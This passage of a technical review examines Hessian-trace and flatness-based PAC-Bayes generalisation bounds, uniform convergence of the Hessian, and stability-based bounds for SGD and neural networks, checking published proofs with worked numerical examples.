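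*Flatness and Generalization* (2026) divides most flatness-based bounds into PAC-Bayes bounds and minima-stability bounds. The minima-stability bounds rely on the fact that SGD with a large step size can settle only in flat minima. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) gives a PAC-Bayes bound with a trace term and a prior fixed at the initial weights. The bound measures the Hessian against a reference matrix and allows the prior and the posterior to have different variances, σ₀² and σ².

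This last freedom leads to an error. With x = σ²/σ₀² and p weights, the divergence contains (p/2)(x − 1 − log x). The proof replaces this with px/2, based on the claim that x − 1 − log x ≤ x for every positive x. The inequality fails when x is below 1/e, about 0.37. At x = 0.01, for example, the left side is 3.6 and the right side is 0.01. Where the inequality does hold, px/2 is at least 0.18p, and the resulting bound on the gap exceeds 1 when the network has more than 11 weights per training example. Zhang and colleagues use the simple choice σ = σ₀, which avoids the problem because the exact term is then zero.

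### Does flatness imply generalisation?

In some settings, the flattest solution is the correct one. Zhang and colleagues analyse matrix sensing, where the learner must recover an unknown low-rank matrix from random linear measurements, using a model of the form WWᵀ. Among solutions with zero training error, the Hessian trace is close to a fixed multiple of the sum of the singular values of WWᵀ. Given enough measurements, the true matrix has the smallest such sum, so the flattest solution recovers it.

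Their fine-tuning results are more mixed. On five of the six datasets, the method with the smaller trace was more accurate than SGD. On Caltech-256, SGD had the largest trace but also the best accuracy, 80.0%, ahead of all four flatness-seeking methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains against the worst weight change within a given radius, gives another exception. When Zhang and colleagues increased the radius from 0.02 to 0.05 on one image dataset, the trace fell from 3,159 to 3,028, but so did accuracy, from 76.6% to 73.8%.

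The main term for SGD in the first table ranks the datasets in nearly the same order as their test errors; only the aircraft and retina datasets change places. But the number of training examples alone gives the same match, so this is weak evidence for the trace. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that "many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile".

In 2023, Wen, Li and Ma showed that in two-layer ReLU networks, flatness provably implies generalisation for some data distributions and architectures, but for others, some of the flattest networks generalise badly. In some of the latter cases, training that minimised sharpness still found a network that generalised, so flatness alone could not explain the generalisation.

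These results do not contradict the PAC-Bayes bound, because its main term contains the Hessian trace on new data and the distance travelled, and a model can be flat on its training data without being flat on new data. For example, suppose each input is one of a vast number of symbols, encoded as a vector with a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, and each label is a random sign. A linear model with the logistic loss starts at zero and learns a weight of 10 or −10 for every symbol in the training set. Its loss and average Hessian trace on the training data are both 0.00005. On a new symbol the weight is still zero, so the loss is 0.69 and the trace is 0.25.

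The weights have moved a distance of 10√n, and the largest loss is about 10. With the training trace as α, the main term √(Cαr²/n) is 0.21, less than a third of the true gap of 0.69. With the trace on new data, it is 15.8, which is a valid bound but vacuous because it exceeds the largest loss. The loss is almost perfectly flat on the training data, whose answers the model has memorised, and the Hessian trace is about 5,500 times larger on new data.

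## How many samples the Hessian needs, and what the bounds leave out

Before training, the memorising model from the end of the previous section has the same Hessian trace, 0.25, on its training data and on new data. After training, the two traces differ by a factor of 5,500. When weights are chosen independently of the data, the law of large numbers keeps the training Hessian close to the expected Hessian. Trained weights depend on the data, so a proof that replaces one trace with the other must bound the difference at every weight vector that training might reach. Such a bound is called uniform convergence of the Hessian.

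In that model it takes several examples per weight. Suppose there are p equally likely symbols, with one weight each, and each symbol always has the same label. With n = p examples, about 37% of the symbols never appear in the training data, and the trace on new data is 0.092 after training. With n = 5p it is 0.0017. Large networks usually have far more weights than examples, and in that case the standard proof gives no useful bound.

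### Covering the ball of weights

Ju and colleagues prove uniform convergence for each layer's block of the loss Hessian. They cover the ball of weight vectors of length at most B with an epsilon-net, a finite set of points such that every vector in the ball lies within ε of one of them. A net of (3B/ε)^p points is enough, where p is the number of weights. For a network with 30,000 weights, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, that number has about 74,000 digits.

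Let K be an upper limit on the norm of the block for any one example, and let p_i be the number of weights in the layer. By the matrix Bernstein inequality, the probability that the training average at a single net point differs from the expected block by more than t is at most 4p_i·exp(−nt²/(2K²)). Multiplying this by the number of net points bounds the probability of such an error anywhere on the net.

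The Hessian-Lipschitz constant covers the gaps between the points. Moving a distance ε changes the training Hessian and the expected Hessian by at most Gε each, so the error anywhere in the ball is at most t + 2Gε. With ε = t/(2G) this is 2t. The logarithm of the number of net points is now p·log(6BG/t), and n must be large enough for the exponent nt²/(2K²) to outweigh it. Solving for t gives the lemma: with probability at least 1 − δ, the error everywhere in the ball is at most

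4K·√(p·log(C₃n/δ)/n),

where C₃ is proportional to BG/K.

A larger G requires a finer net, but the sample bound depends only on the logarithm of the net's size. The table assumes B = K and shows the effect for the three-layer network with 100 units per layer, using both the explicit G and the much smaller constant from the straight-line calculation.

| Hessian-Lipschitz constant | Error bound at n = 45,000 | Examples needed for an error of K |
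|---|---|---|
| 5,400 | 14.8K | 12.5 million |
| 2.9 × 10²⁸ | 28.7K | 40 million |

Making the constant 5 × 10²⁴ times larger less than doubles the error. Exponential growth of G with depth likewise adds only a linear term to the logarithm. If G grows tenfold with each layer, 50 layers add 115 to it. Both errors in the table are still useless, because two averages of matrices with norm at most K differ by at most 2K. The errors are this large because of the number of weights, so improving G cannot fix them.

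The printed constants need two corrections. First, the lemma uses 𝓗_i, the curvature along the direction in which training moved the weights, where it should use K. In the earlier example of a million-weight layer whose block is the identity matrix, a move of length 0.1 makes 𝓗_i only 0.01, but the block has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 1,000. Second, matrix Bernstein bounds the spectral norm, but the lemma uses the Frobenius norm. Hoeffding's inequality for random vectors gives a Frobenius bound with slightly worse constants, provided K limits the Frobenius norm.

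Zhang and colleagues apply the same argument to the full Hessian, with the largest trace α as K. This is valid if α bounds the sum of the absolute eigenvalues. The trace in their formula doesn't guarantee this, because eigenvalues of opposite sign cancel. For example, the Hessian of w₁w₂ has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so its trace is zero.

### The remainder with its dimensions written out

Both PAC-Bayes theorems end with a remainder of order n^(−3/4). Ju and colleagues define this to mean that, for large enough n, the remainder is at most C·n^(−3/4), where the constant C does not grow with n but may depend on the number of weights p, the curvature and ρ.

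Part of the remainder comes from the difference between the empirical and population Hessians. In the layer-wise theorem of Ju and colleagues, this part is the uniform error between the two Hessians times the Frobenius norm of the noise covariance. That norm is of order 1/√n, so the product is of order √p/n, times K and a logarithm. For ResNet-34, with about 21 million weights and n = 45,000 training images, √p/n alone is 0.10, which looks small next to a main term of 0.30.

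But that theorem puts all the noise in a layer on a single line, and the previous section explained why this choice is not legitimate. Isotropic noise of variance σ² has a covariance with Frobenius norm σ²√p, which adds a second factor of √p. The proof of Zhang and colleagues contains both factors, although the term σ²√p/√n in their proof sketch shows only one. Written out, the term is

2ασ²p·√(log(C₃n/δ))/(λ√n).

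With σ = 0.01, λ = 0.5 and α set to the reported trace of 4,128, this is about 160,000 before the logarithmic factor, while the loss cannot exceed 1.

The other part is the cubic remainder of the Taylor expansion. Zhang and colleagues bound it by C₁σ³, which is a millionth of C₁ at σ = 0.01. But the noise vector has 21 million entries of typical size 0.01, so its length is about 46. The bound from the opening section uses the cube of that length and comes to about ρ/6 × 96,000. A factor of p^(3/2), roughly 10¹¹, is hidden in C₁.

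The cubic remainder is therefore below 1 only if ρ is below about 6 × 10⁻⁵. Logistic regression on inputs of length 1 has ρ = 0.096, which is more than 1,500 times too large. Because ρ is not inside a logarithm in this term, overestimating it increases the remainder by the same factor. The theorem also multiplies the remainder by 1 + 1/λ, which is 3 at λ = 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues call their bound non-vacuous based on the measured traces. But the traces determine only the main term, and the proof gives no useful limit on the rest of the bound at these sizes.

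### Why the measured error is so much smaller

The 3% error that Zhang and colleagues measured does not contradict this calculation, because a bound based on ρ must hold even for noise in the worst direction, and random noise does not point in that direction.

For a logistic model with 21 million weights and one input vector a of length 1, the bound on the cubic remainder is 0.096/6 × 96,000, or about 1,500. Here 0.096 is the Hessian's Lipschitz constant and 96,000 is roughly the cube of the noise vector's length, about 46. But the loss depends on the weights only through their inner product with a, which the noise changes by about 0.01. A bound based on that change is 2.6 × 10⁻⁸. The curvature of real networks is less concentrated than this, but their noise also spreads over many directions in which the loss hardly curves.

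Symmetry removes most of the remaining error. Gaussian noise is as likely to be −U as U, and the cubic terms of the two have opposite signs, so they cancel on average, as the gradient terms do. The error is then of fourth order, and in the logistic example it is at most 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. This argument needs a bounded fourth derivative, which networks with tanh or GELU have on bounded regions. A Lipschitz Hessian is not enough. For example, the function |w|³/6 has ρ = 1 but takes the same value at w and −w, so at w = 0 nothing cancels and the error equals the full cubic bound.

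Measuring noise by its Euclidean length also loosens the bound in a layered network. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 on a 100 by 100 weight matrix has length 1, but its spectral norm is only about 0.2. In the three-layer example, the total noise has length 1.7, and even the constant 77 from the straight-line calculation gives a remainder bound of 67. Using the spectral norm of 0.2 per layer in that calculation, and allowing the weight matrices to grow to norm 1.2 along the way, lowers the bound to 1.2 without any new assumption, though this is still too large to be useful.

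None of these effects rules out a substantial error at a particular noise level, as the ResNet-50 measurements in the previous section showed.

### More weights than examples

An n^(−3/4) remainder must eventually fall below an n^(−1/2) main term. For the Hessian comparison, the number of examples this takes has a simple form. With the noise variance that Zhang and colleagues choose, the ratio of the comparison term to the main term is

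2p·√(log(C₃n/δ)) / ((1−λ)√n),

and α, r and the largest loss C all drop out. At λ = 0.5, the ratio is below 1 only when n exceeds 16p² times the logarithm. For ResNet-34, that is more than 7 × 10¹⁵ examples.

Much of this is an artefact of the proof, which first bounds the whole matrix and then converts the result into a bound on the trace, introducing a factor of √p. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the trace, which is a single number for each example, avoids the conversion. The requirement becomes n > 2p times a logarithm, or about 840 million examples if the logarithm is 20, compared with the 45,000 in CIFAR-10.

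The cubic term shrinks even more slowly relative to the main term. With a hundred times more data, σ³ falls by a factor of about 32 and the main term by a factor of 10, so the ratio between them falls only about threefold.

Any proof that covers the full Hessian needs n ≥ p in general. In linear regression with p uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, each example's Hessian has rank one, so if n < p, the training loss is flat in at least one direction where the expected loss has curvature 1. Similarly, in a deep network with ten classes, the Gauss-Newton term of each example has rank at most 10, so on 45,000 images it is zero in about 98% of ResNet-34's 21 million dimensions. Whether this matters depends on whether the expected loss is also nearly flat in those directions.

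When p exceeds n, it is usually better to skip the comparison and use the version of the PAC-Bayes bound that keeps only the training trace. This version drops the comparison term but still has the cubic remainder.

### Landscapes of the training loss

The net argument predates its use in PAC-Bayes bounds. Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, used it to show that the training loss has the same shape as the expected loss. They make three assumptions on a ball of radius r:

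- The gradient for a random example has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, with scale τ.
- The curvature in any fixed direction has at most exponential tails, with scale τ².
- The Hessian for each example is Lipschitz, and the average of its constants over the data is at most τ³p^c for some fixed power c.

If n is at least Cp·log p, then with high probability the spectral norm of the Hessian error is at most τ²·√(Cp·log n/n) everywhere in the ball. The Lipschitz constant affects C only through the exponent c, which leaves enough room for realistic inputs. For example, the Lipschitz constant of a sigmoid model grows with the cube of the input's length, which is about d^(3/2) for d inputs of order one.

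Their second theorem matches the stationary points of the two losses one to one, minima with minima and saddles with saddles. It requires every eigenvalue of the expected loss's Hessian to be at least μ in absolute value wherever the gradient of that loss has norm at most g. The distance between matching points is then at most (2τ/μ)·√(Cp·log n/n). For this distance bound, n must also be large compared with the square of the largest third derivative of the expected loss, so ρ is again outside the logarithm, and a tenfold larger ρ can require a hundred times more data.

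Mei and colleagues study a linear classifier with a sigmoid output and squared error, which is a non-convex problem. They show that the training loss has a single local minimum once n ≥ C·d·log d, and that gradient descent converges to it at a rate that doesn't depend on n or d. They prove similar results for regression with outliers and for a mixture of two Gaussians, where the two best solutions differ only in the order of the centres.

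The matching theorem does not apply to the two-weight network or to ReLU networks. Their rescaling symmetry makes the curvature zero in some directions at the minima, so μ cannot be positive. The uniform bound on the Hessian does not need μ and applies to smooth networks, but it still needs more examples than weights.

*On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk*, by Jin, Liu, Ge and Jordan, makes smoothness assumptions only about the expected loss. The training loss may have kinks and spurious minima, as long as it stays within ν of the expected loss everywhere. The aim is to find an approximate second-order stationary point of the expected loss, with gradient norm at most g and no curvature below −√(ρg). The algorithm runs stochastic gradient descent on the training loss, smoothed by averaging over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.

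Smoothing causes errors of its own, and the errors grow with the number of weights. Up to constant factors, the gradient of the smoothed loss is wrong by ρpσ² + ν/σ and its Hessian by ρσ√p + ν/σ². Choosing σ = √(g/(ρp)) makes the first term of each sum equal to the tolerance, g for the gradient and √(ρg) for the Hessian. The second terms then limit ν, and the Hessian gives the stricter condition:

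ν ≤ √(g³/ρ)/p.

With ρ = 1, g = 0.01 and 1,000 weights, the two losses may differ by at most about one millionth. Jin and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can tolerate a larger difference with only polynomially many evaluations of the training loss. With unlimited evaluations the factor 1/p disappears, so the tolerance depends on dimension only because computation is limited.

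Under this condition, if ν shrinks like √(p/n), then n must be of order ρp³/g³, which is proportional to ρ. For a single ReLU unit with Gaussian inputs, the expected loss is smooth away from zero weights, and ρ is of order p on the region that Jin and colleagues consider. The requirement is then p⁴/g³, which is their result for this problem. With 100 weights and g = 0.1, this is 10¹¹ examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

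### Counting fewer dimensions

The number of weights appears in these bounds because the covering net must cover every direction. If only some directions matter, a smaller covering net is enough. Mei and colleagues use this when only s of the weights are non-zero. For weight vectors and directions this sparse, the Hessian error is at most τ²·√(C·s·log(np)/n). With a million weights, 100 of them non-zero, and 10,000 examples, s·log(np)/n is 0.23, while p·log(n)/n is 921. To locate the minimum, they also assume that the gradient depends on the weights only through a single linear function of them, which is true of linear classifiers but not of deep networks.

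*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) applies the same three steps to weights confined to a subspace of dimension k. Using a net of that subspace replaces p with k, so the error is of order √(k·log n/n). With k = 1,000 and n = 45,000 that is about 0.5, compared with 71 for all 21 million weights of ResNet-34. The subspace must be fixed before training, as it can be when a practitioner freezes most of a network. The directions in which an ordinary training run moves do not qualify, because they depend on the data.

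Some proofs avoid the net. For logistic regression, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) uses symmetrisation, which compares the training Hessian with a version in which each example has a random sign. For d input features, the error of the average Hessian is of order √(d/n), up to logarithms. The proof still requires n to exceed d times a power of log d, so, as the rank argument above suggests, avoiding the net doesn't remove the dependence on dimension.

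Another option is to measure how many directions are curved. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) relates the rank of the expected loss's Hessian at a minimum to an older measure, MacKay's effective dimension. The effective dimension is the sum of h/(h + s) over the Hessian's eigenvalues h, so eigenvalues well above the threshold s count as almost 1 and those well below it as almost 0. Suppose the kth eigenvalue is 1/k, similar to the power laws measured in trained networks. With 21 million weights and s = 0.001, the rank is 21 million, but the effective dimension is about 10,000, which is about a fifth of the number of CIFAR-10 training images.

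The effective dimension cannot replace p in the uniform bound, because it describes the curvature at one weight vector, whereas the net has to cover all the weights that training might have reached. Directions that are flat at one point can be curved at another, and ρ limits how quickly the curvature can change. A proof that uses the effective dimension would therefore need ρ to be small, and ρ would appear in its bound outside any logarithm.

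Estimating a function of the Hessian, such as its average eigenvalue, can take fewer samples than estimating the whole matrix. *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension* (2025) includes a concentration lemma for Lipschitz functions of the Hessian, proved with Gaussian inputs. In linear regression with 10,000 weights, 10,000 examples and independent standard normal inputs, the expected Hessian is the identity. The eigenvalues of the training Hessian range from about 0 to 4, but their average is within about 0.0001 of 1. A PAC-Bayes bound with isotropic noise needs only that average, times p. As before, the concentration result holds at fixed weights, and extending it to trained weights requires the net again.

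Held-out data solves the problem for the trace, because the trained weights don't depend on it and so no covering net is needed. With 5,000 held-out examples, and a trace between 0 and α for each, the average trace is within 0.023α of its expected value with 99% confidence, regardless of the number of weights. For a loss between 0 and 1, the same examples also give the expected loss to within 0.023 at the same confidence, without using the Hessian.

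## Generalisation proofs that need less smoothness, or another kind

The Hessian-trace bounds need a Lipschitz Hessian throughout the region that training might reach, and their proof gives useful bounds only when there are far more examples than weights. Other generalisation proofs use only the smoothness constant β, the small model Hessian of a wide network, or no second derivatives at all. Several of them analyse the training algorithm instead of covering a region of weight space, so the number of weights does not appear in their bounds.

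### Stability and the smoothness constant

A learning algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if swapping any one training example for another changes the expected loss of the trained model, on any given example, by at most ε. Its expected generalisation gap is then at most ε. This holds because a training example and a fresh one come from the same distribution, so exchanging their roles doesn't change any average, and the gap equals the average effect of one swap on the loss. The memorising model of the previous section is unstable because its loss on a symbol rises from 0.00005 to 0.69 if that symbol drops out of the training set.

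*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) bounds ε for SGD by comparing two runs on training sets that differ in one example, with the same starting weights and the same random order. If the slope of the loss never exceeds G, bounding the distance δ between the runs is enough. Most steps use an example that the two sets share, so the two gradients differ by at most βδ, and a step of size η multiplies δ by at most 1 + ηβ. With probability 1/n the step uses the example that differs, which adds at most 2ηG to δ.

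For a convex loss and η ≤ 2/β, the steps on shared examples do not increase δ, and ε is at most 2G²/n times the sum of the step sizes. The constant β only limits the step size. The memorising model has a convex loss with G = 1. To reach a weight of 10, its step sizes on each symbol must add up to about 22,000, because the slope shrinks as the weight grows. The bound on ε is then about 44,000, so it rightly gives no guarantee.

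Deep networks have non-convex losses, and the factor 1 + ηβ then compounds. With ηβ = 0.1, it reaches 2.5 × 10⁴¹ after 1,000 steps. Hardt and colleagues therefore let the step size fall as c/t. From step t₀ to step T the distance then grows by a factor of at most (T/t₀)^(βc), and the chance that SGD has already met the differing example by step t₀ is at most t₀/n. For a loss between 0 and 1, the best t₀ gives

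ε ≤ (1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1) · (2cG²)^(1/(1+βc)) · T^(βc/(1+βc)).

Here β appears in an exponent. With n = T = 45,000 and 2cG² = 1, the bound is 0.009 for βc = 1 and 0.41 for βc = 10. But the network hardly trains when βc is small. For example, with c = 1/β, the error along a direction whose curvature is a hundredth of β is still about 90% of its initial value after 45,000 steps. The bound is also the same for real and random labels, because uniform stability takes the worst case over all data sets.

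### Curvature at the starting point

Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, average over data sets instead of taking the worst one, and use a Lipschitz Hessian to replace β with something local. The difference between the two runs' gradients is δ times an average of the Hessian along the segment that joins them. If both runs are still near the starting weights w₁, that Hessian is close to the one at w₁. A step on a shared example therefore multiplies δ by at most 1 + ηξ, where

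ξ = ‖∇²ℓ(w₁)‖ + (ρ/2)(d₁ + d₂),

and d₁ and d₂ are the distances that the two runs have moved. In the final bound, a constant γ takes the place of β. It combines the average curvature at w₁ with ρ times an estimate of the distance moved, and never exceeds β. The bound also shrinks with the expected loss, so a starting point with low loss and low curvature gives a better guarantee. Kuzborskij and Lampert propose choosing among pre-trained networks on this basis.

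They trained a convolutional network with 18,000 weights on handwritten digits and estimated G = 79, β = 1,692 and ρ = 3,824 from the largest values seen in training. Their bound was about ten times tighter than that of Hardt and colleagues. The ratio β/ρ is 0.44, so even if the curvature at w₁ were zero, the local estimate would exceed β once the runs had moved more than 0.44 on average. The network used max-pooling, which has kinks, so strictly neither β nor ρ is finite.

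The step size is a more serious problem. The theorem requires c ≤ 1/(4(2β log T)²), which is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the measured β and 1,000 steps. The experiment used c = 0.001, two million times larger. A small change to the proof relaxes the condition to c ≤ 1/(4β log T). Under that condition, the distance between the runs grows by a factor of at most e^(1/4), about 1.28, over the whole run, even with the worst-case β. Using local curvature instead can tighten the bound on the distance by at most 22%. The idea that curvature near the start governs stability is reasonable, but this proof applies only to step sizes at which that curvature makes little difference.

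### When only negative curvature matters

When η ≤ 1/β, a gradient step brings two runs closer along directions of positive curvature and moves them apart only along directions of negative curvature. If every eigenvalue of the Hessian between the runs is at least −κ, the step multiplies their distance by at most 1 + ηκ, however large β is.

Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, combine this with the 1/√m law for the model Hessian. Their network has one hidden layer, fixed output weights ±1/√m and squared error. The Gauss-Newton term has no negative eigenvalues, so κ is at most the prediction error times a model Hessian of order 1/√m. After T steps the runs are at most about √(ηT) apart, and the prediction error may grow in proportion to that distance. So κ is of order √(ηT/m), and its effect over T steps stays bounded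 if κηT is at most a constant, which requires a width of order (ηT)³. To show that the training loss also falls, they need a width of order (ηT)⁵.

If the labels have no noise, training with a constant step size for T = nᵃ steps at width n⁵ᵃ gives an expected loss of order D²/nᵃ, for any a up to 1. Here D is the distance from the initial weights to the nearest weights that fit the training data exactly. With n = 45,000 training examples, this requires about 2 × 10²³ hidden units for a = 1 and about 4 × 10¹¹ for a = ½.

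This proof does not use the Hessian's Lipschitz constant ρ (Richards and Kuzborskij use the symbol ρ for the smoothness constant). It needs a bound on φ″, which limits the model Hessian at every weight vector, so how fast the Hessian changes does not matter. The proof also assumes that φ is bounded, as sigmoid and tanh are, though Richards and Kuzborskij note that a local analysis could remove this condition.

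ReLU is a harder case because its kinks can produce unlimited negative curvature. In the earlier example ½(ReLU(w) − 1)², suppose two runs start at w = −0.001 and w = 0.001 with η = 0.1. The first has zero gradient and does not move, while the second moves to about 0.101. One step multiplies the distance between them by about 51.

Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, need a much smaller width because they use the logistic loss, whose slope with respect to the network's output is never larger than the loss. The negative curvature is then at most κ₁R²/√m times the training loss, where R bounds the length of the inputs, so the loss surface becomes closer to convex as the training loss falls.

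To use this, they must also bound the loss between the two runs. Suppose the largest loss on a segment of length d is M and occurs in the interior. The slope along the segment is zero at that point, and the curvature is at least −κ₁R²M/√m on the whole segment. The loss at each end is therefore at least M(1 − κ₁R²d²/(2√m)). If the width m is large compared with d⁴, the loss between the runs is at most a constant multiple of the larger loss at the ends.

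Suppose the initial tangent kernel separates the classes with margin g, and the initial outputs are at most 1 in absolute value. After T steps, the expected gap is at most

24κ₀²R²(2 + log T)²/(g²n), given a width of at least 4,096κ₁²R⁴(2 + log T)⁴/g⁴.

With T = n steps, the expected loss is of order 1/n, up to logarithms, and the required width grows only like log⁴ n. Doubling the number of examples from 45,000 raises the required width by 24%, whereas a requirement proportional to n³ would grow eightfold. The constants are still large. For tanh with R = 1, g = 0.5 and n = T = 45,000, the theorem requires a billion units and bounds the gap by 0.34. At g = 0.1, it requires 6 × 10¹¹ units and the bound is 8.6, which is larger than the loss of 0.69 from guessing.

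### Stability of deep networks and transformers

These curvature arguments are hard to extend to deep networks, because their model Hessian is small only in a region around the initial weights. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which studies networks trained by gradient descent and SGD, reports that stability proofs for regression had reached excess risk of order 1/√n for shallow networks with smooth activations, and that stability guarantees for deep smooth networks in classification are more recent. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (2025) proves uniform-stability bounds for deep networks of finite width under a training method that rescales gradients with the Gauss-Newton matrix.

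*Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) studies the deep ReLU network with the smallest weights among those that fit the data exactly, instead of the path that training takes. Its hypothesis is that stability originates in the early layers and later layers preserve it. This removes the need for β, but it applies to training only if gradient descent gets close to that solution. Taheri and Thrampoulidis note that the known results on this kind of convergence become relevant only after exponentially many steps.

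*Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) applies the bounds of Hardt and colleagues to compare full attention with sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a few others. If both use the same learning rate schedule, the comparison depends only on G and β. It requires bounded weights, because neither constant is finite over all weights, as the two-token attention example showed. In the experiments, attention restricted to the highest-scoring tokens trained faster and generalised well.

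*Precise gradient descent training dynamics for finite-width multi-layer neural networks* (2025) takes a different approach, estimating the generalisation error at each step of gradient descent with an algorithm that uses φ″. For a two-layer ReLU network with φ″ set to zero, the estimates fluctuated widely and drifted away from the theoretical error over 50 steps. They stayed accurate for a smoothed ReLU equal to x²/2 between 0 and 1 and to x − ½ above 1. This function's second derivative jumps, so κ₂ does not exist. Two derivatives were enough in practice, although the theorem formally assumes more smoothness.

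### A PAC-Bayes bound for one deterministic run

The PAC-Bayes bounds discussed earlier apply to weights with added noise, and extending them to weights without noise requires ρ. *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes* (Clerico, Farghly and colleagues, 2022) adds no noise. Its prior is the distribution of the random initial weights, with density q₀, and its posterior is the distribution of the weights after gradient descent.

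Training changes the density because nearby runs converge. For the one-weight objective λw²/2, gradient descent with tiny steps shrinks every starting point by the factor e^(−λt), so the density around each run rises by e^(λt). In general the logarithm of the density rises at a rate equal to the Hessian trace. If F is the training objective and the loss lies between 0 and 1, then after training for a time τ, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data and the initial weights,

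kl(L̂, L) ≤ (1/n)[log(q₀(w₀)/q₀(w_τ)) + ∫₀^τ Tr ∇²F(w_t) dt + log(2√n/δ)].

Here L̂ and L are the training and expected loss at the final weights, and kl(u, v) = u log(u/v) + (1−u) log((1−u)/(1−v)). When the training loss is zero, L is at most 1 − e^(−B), where B is the right-hand side. For steps of finite size η, the integral becomes the sum of −log det(I − η∇²F(w_k)) over the steps k.

The formula uses second derivatives only at the weights that training visits, so it does not depend on ρ. However, the proof needs each update to be reversible, so it assumes η ≤ 1/(2β) on a region that contains the path with high probability. This excludes training at the edge of stability, where the top eigenvalue is four times the 1/(2η) that the assumption allows. Anyone with enough computing power can evaluate the bound from a single training run.

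The bound inevitably worsens with training time, because the density concentrates at the minima. With a Hessian trace of 4,000, 45,000 examples and zero final training loss, the trace term alone gives a bound of 0.59 after 1,000 steps of size 0.01 and 0.9999 after 10,000. Momentum worsens it further. With momentum 0.9, each step raises the log-density by 0.105 per weight, whatever the curvature. The printed bound subtracts this amount, but the determinant of the update shows that it should be added. For a million weights, this adds 2.3 to B at every step, so the bound becomes useless within a few steps.

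### Smooth activations and independence of width

Smoothness can also limit what a network can represent. Suppose the output weights have length at most a, the hidden weight matrix has spectral norm at most s, and the inputs have length at most R. As the section on activation functions explained, ReLU networks within these limits can fit more arbitrary labels as they get wider. Vardi and colleagues put the number of labels at order m(asR)²/ε² for width m, margin ε and high-dimensional inputs. This happens because applying a function with a kink to each entry of a matrix can increase its spectral norm. A square matrix of width 10,000 with random entries ±0.01 has a spectral norm of about 2. Taking absolute values, which two ReLUs can do, makes every entry 0.01 and raises the norm to 100.

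This cannot happen if φ has a power series φ(z) = c₁z + c₂z² + … that is valid for |z| up to sR. Let φ̃ be the same series with every coefficient replaced by its absolute value. Then n ≥ (a·φ̃(sR)/ε)² examples are enough to bring the Rademacher complexity down to ε, at any width. The Rademacher complexity measures how well the class of networks can fit random signs, and it bounds the generalisation gap.

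A single power j shows why the width drops out. The function Σ_i v_i(w_i·x)ʲ is linear in the products of j input entries. Its coefficient vector has length at most a·sʲ, because the entrywise jth power of the matrix of inner products w_i·w_k has norm at most s²ʲ. A linear function of this length on features of length Rʲ has complexity at most a(sR)ʲ/√n. Adding up the powers gives the result.

The bound requires very large samples for functions close to ReLU. Vardi and colleagues smooth ReLU with the error function, using a parameter r for sharpness. With a = s = R = 1 and ε = 0.1, their bound on φ̃ gives the following sample sizes.

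| Sharpness r | Largest difference from ReLU | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 414 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 390,000 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 19 billion |

The constants κ₀, κ₁ and κ₂ do not determine which activations qualify. The Taylor series of tanh converges only for |z| below π/2, and those of the sigmoid, softplus and SiLU only for |z| below π, so the theorem covers these activations only when sR is small. The series for GELU converges everywhere. For deeper networks, Vardi and colleagues prove a similar result only when the activation is a power of its input, and with three hidden layers of squaring activations the complexity grows like s¹⁴.

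### Proofs that need only slopes

Replacing the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm removes the need for smoothness. Vardi and colleagues show that, if s now bounds the Frobenius norm, about (κ₀asR/ε)² examples suffice, up to logarithmic factors, for one hidden layer and any activation with φ(0) = 0 and a finite κ₀, including ReLU. But a matrix with spectral norm 1 and width 10,000 can have Frobenius norm 100, which multiplies the sample size by 10,000. For a convolutional layer followed by a linear output layer, the spectral norm is enough even without smoothness, but the sample size is multiplied by the largest number of patches that share an input coordinate, which is 9 for 3 by 3 patches that move one pixel at a time.

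For deep networks, the margin bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro requires κ₀ but not κ₁ or κ₂. It grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms, which can be exponential in depth. Clerico and colleagues describe a later bound by Nagarajan and Kolter that avoids this exponential dependence, but scales inversely with the smallest absolute input to any unit on the training data. For ReLU, this input is the distance to the nearest kink, and the dependence on it makes the bound vacuous in practice. Weight normalisation avoids the product by design, and Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues use it to bound the generalisation gap at order √(L/n), independent of width.

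Recent transformer bounds are mostly of this first-order kind. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) bounds the Lipschitz constant of an attention layer by 6HA²B²N³, for H heads, dimension N, and inputs and weights with entries of at most A and B. This bound does not depend on the number of tokens. With 12 heads, N = 768 and A = B = 1, it is 3 × 10¹⁰ per layer, and the product over 12 layers is about 10¹²⁶. A covering argument uses only the natural logarithm of this product, about 290, but multiplies it by the number of weights. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a covering argument, and obtains rates that are optimal up to constant factors by using the ranks and norms of the weight matrices.

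*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) uses weight noise with ReLU units, but keeps the noise so small that, with high probability, no unit switches on or off. The kinks then do not matter. The permitted standard deviation shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of units, which increases the divergence term of a PAC-Bayes bound.

The table compares the proofs, with the Hessian-trace bound for reference. "Derived" means the proof obtains the property from the architecture and activation function.

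| Proof | Smoothness it uses | Assumed or derived | Rate for the gap or the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
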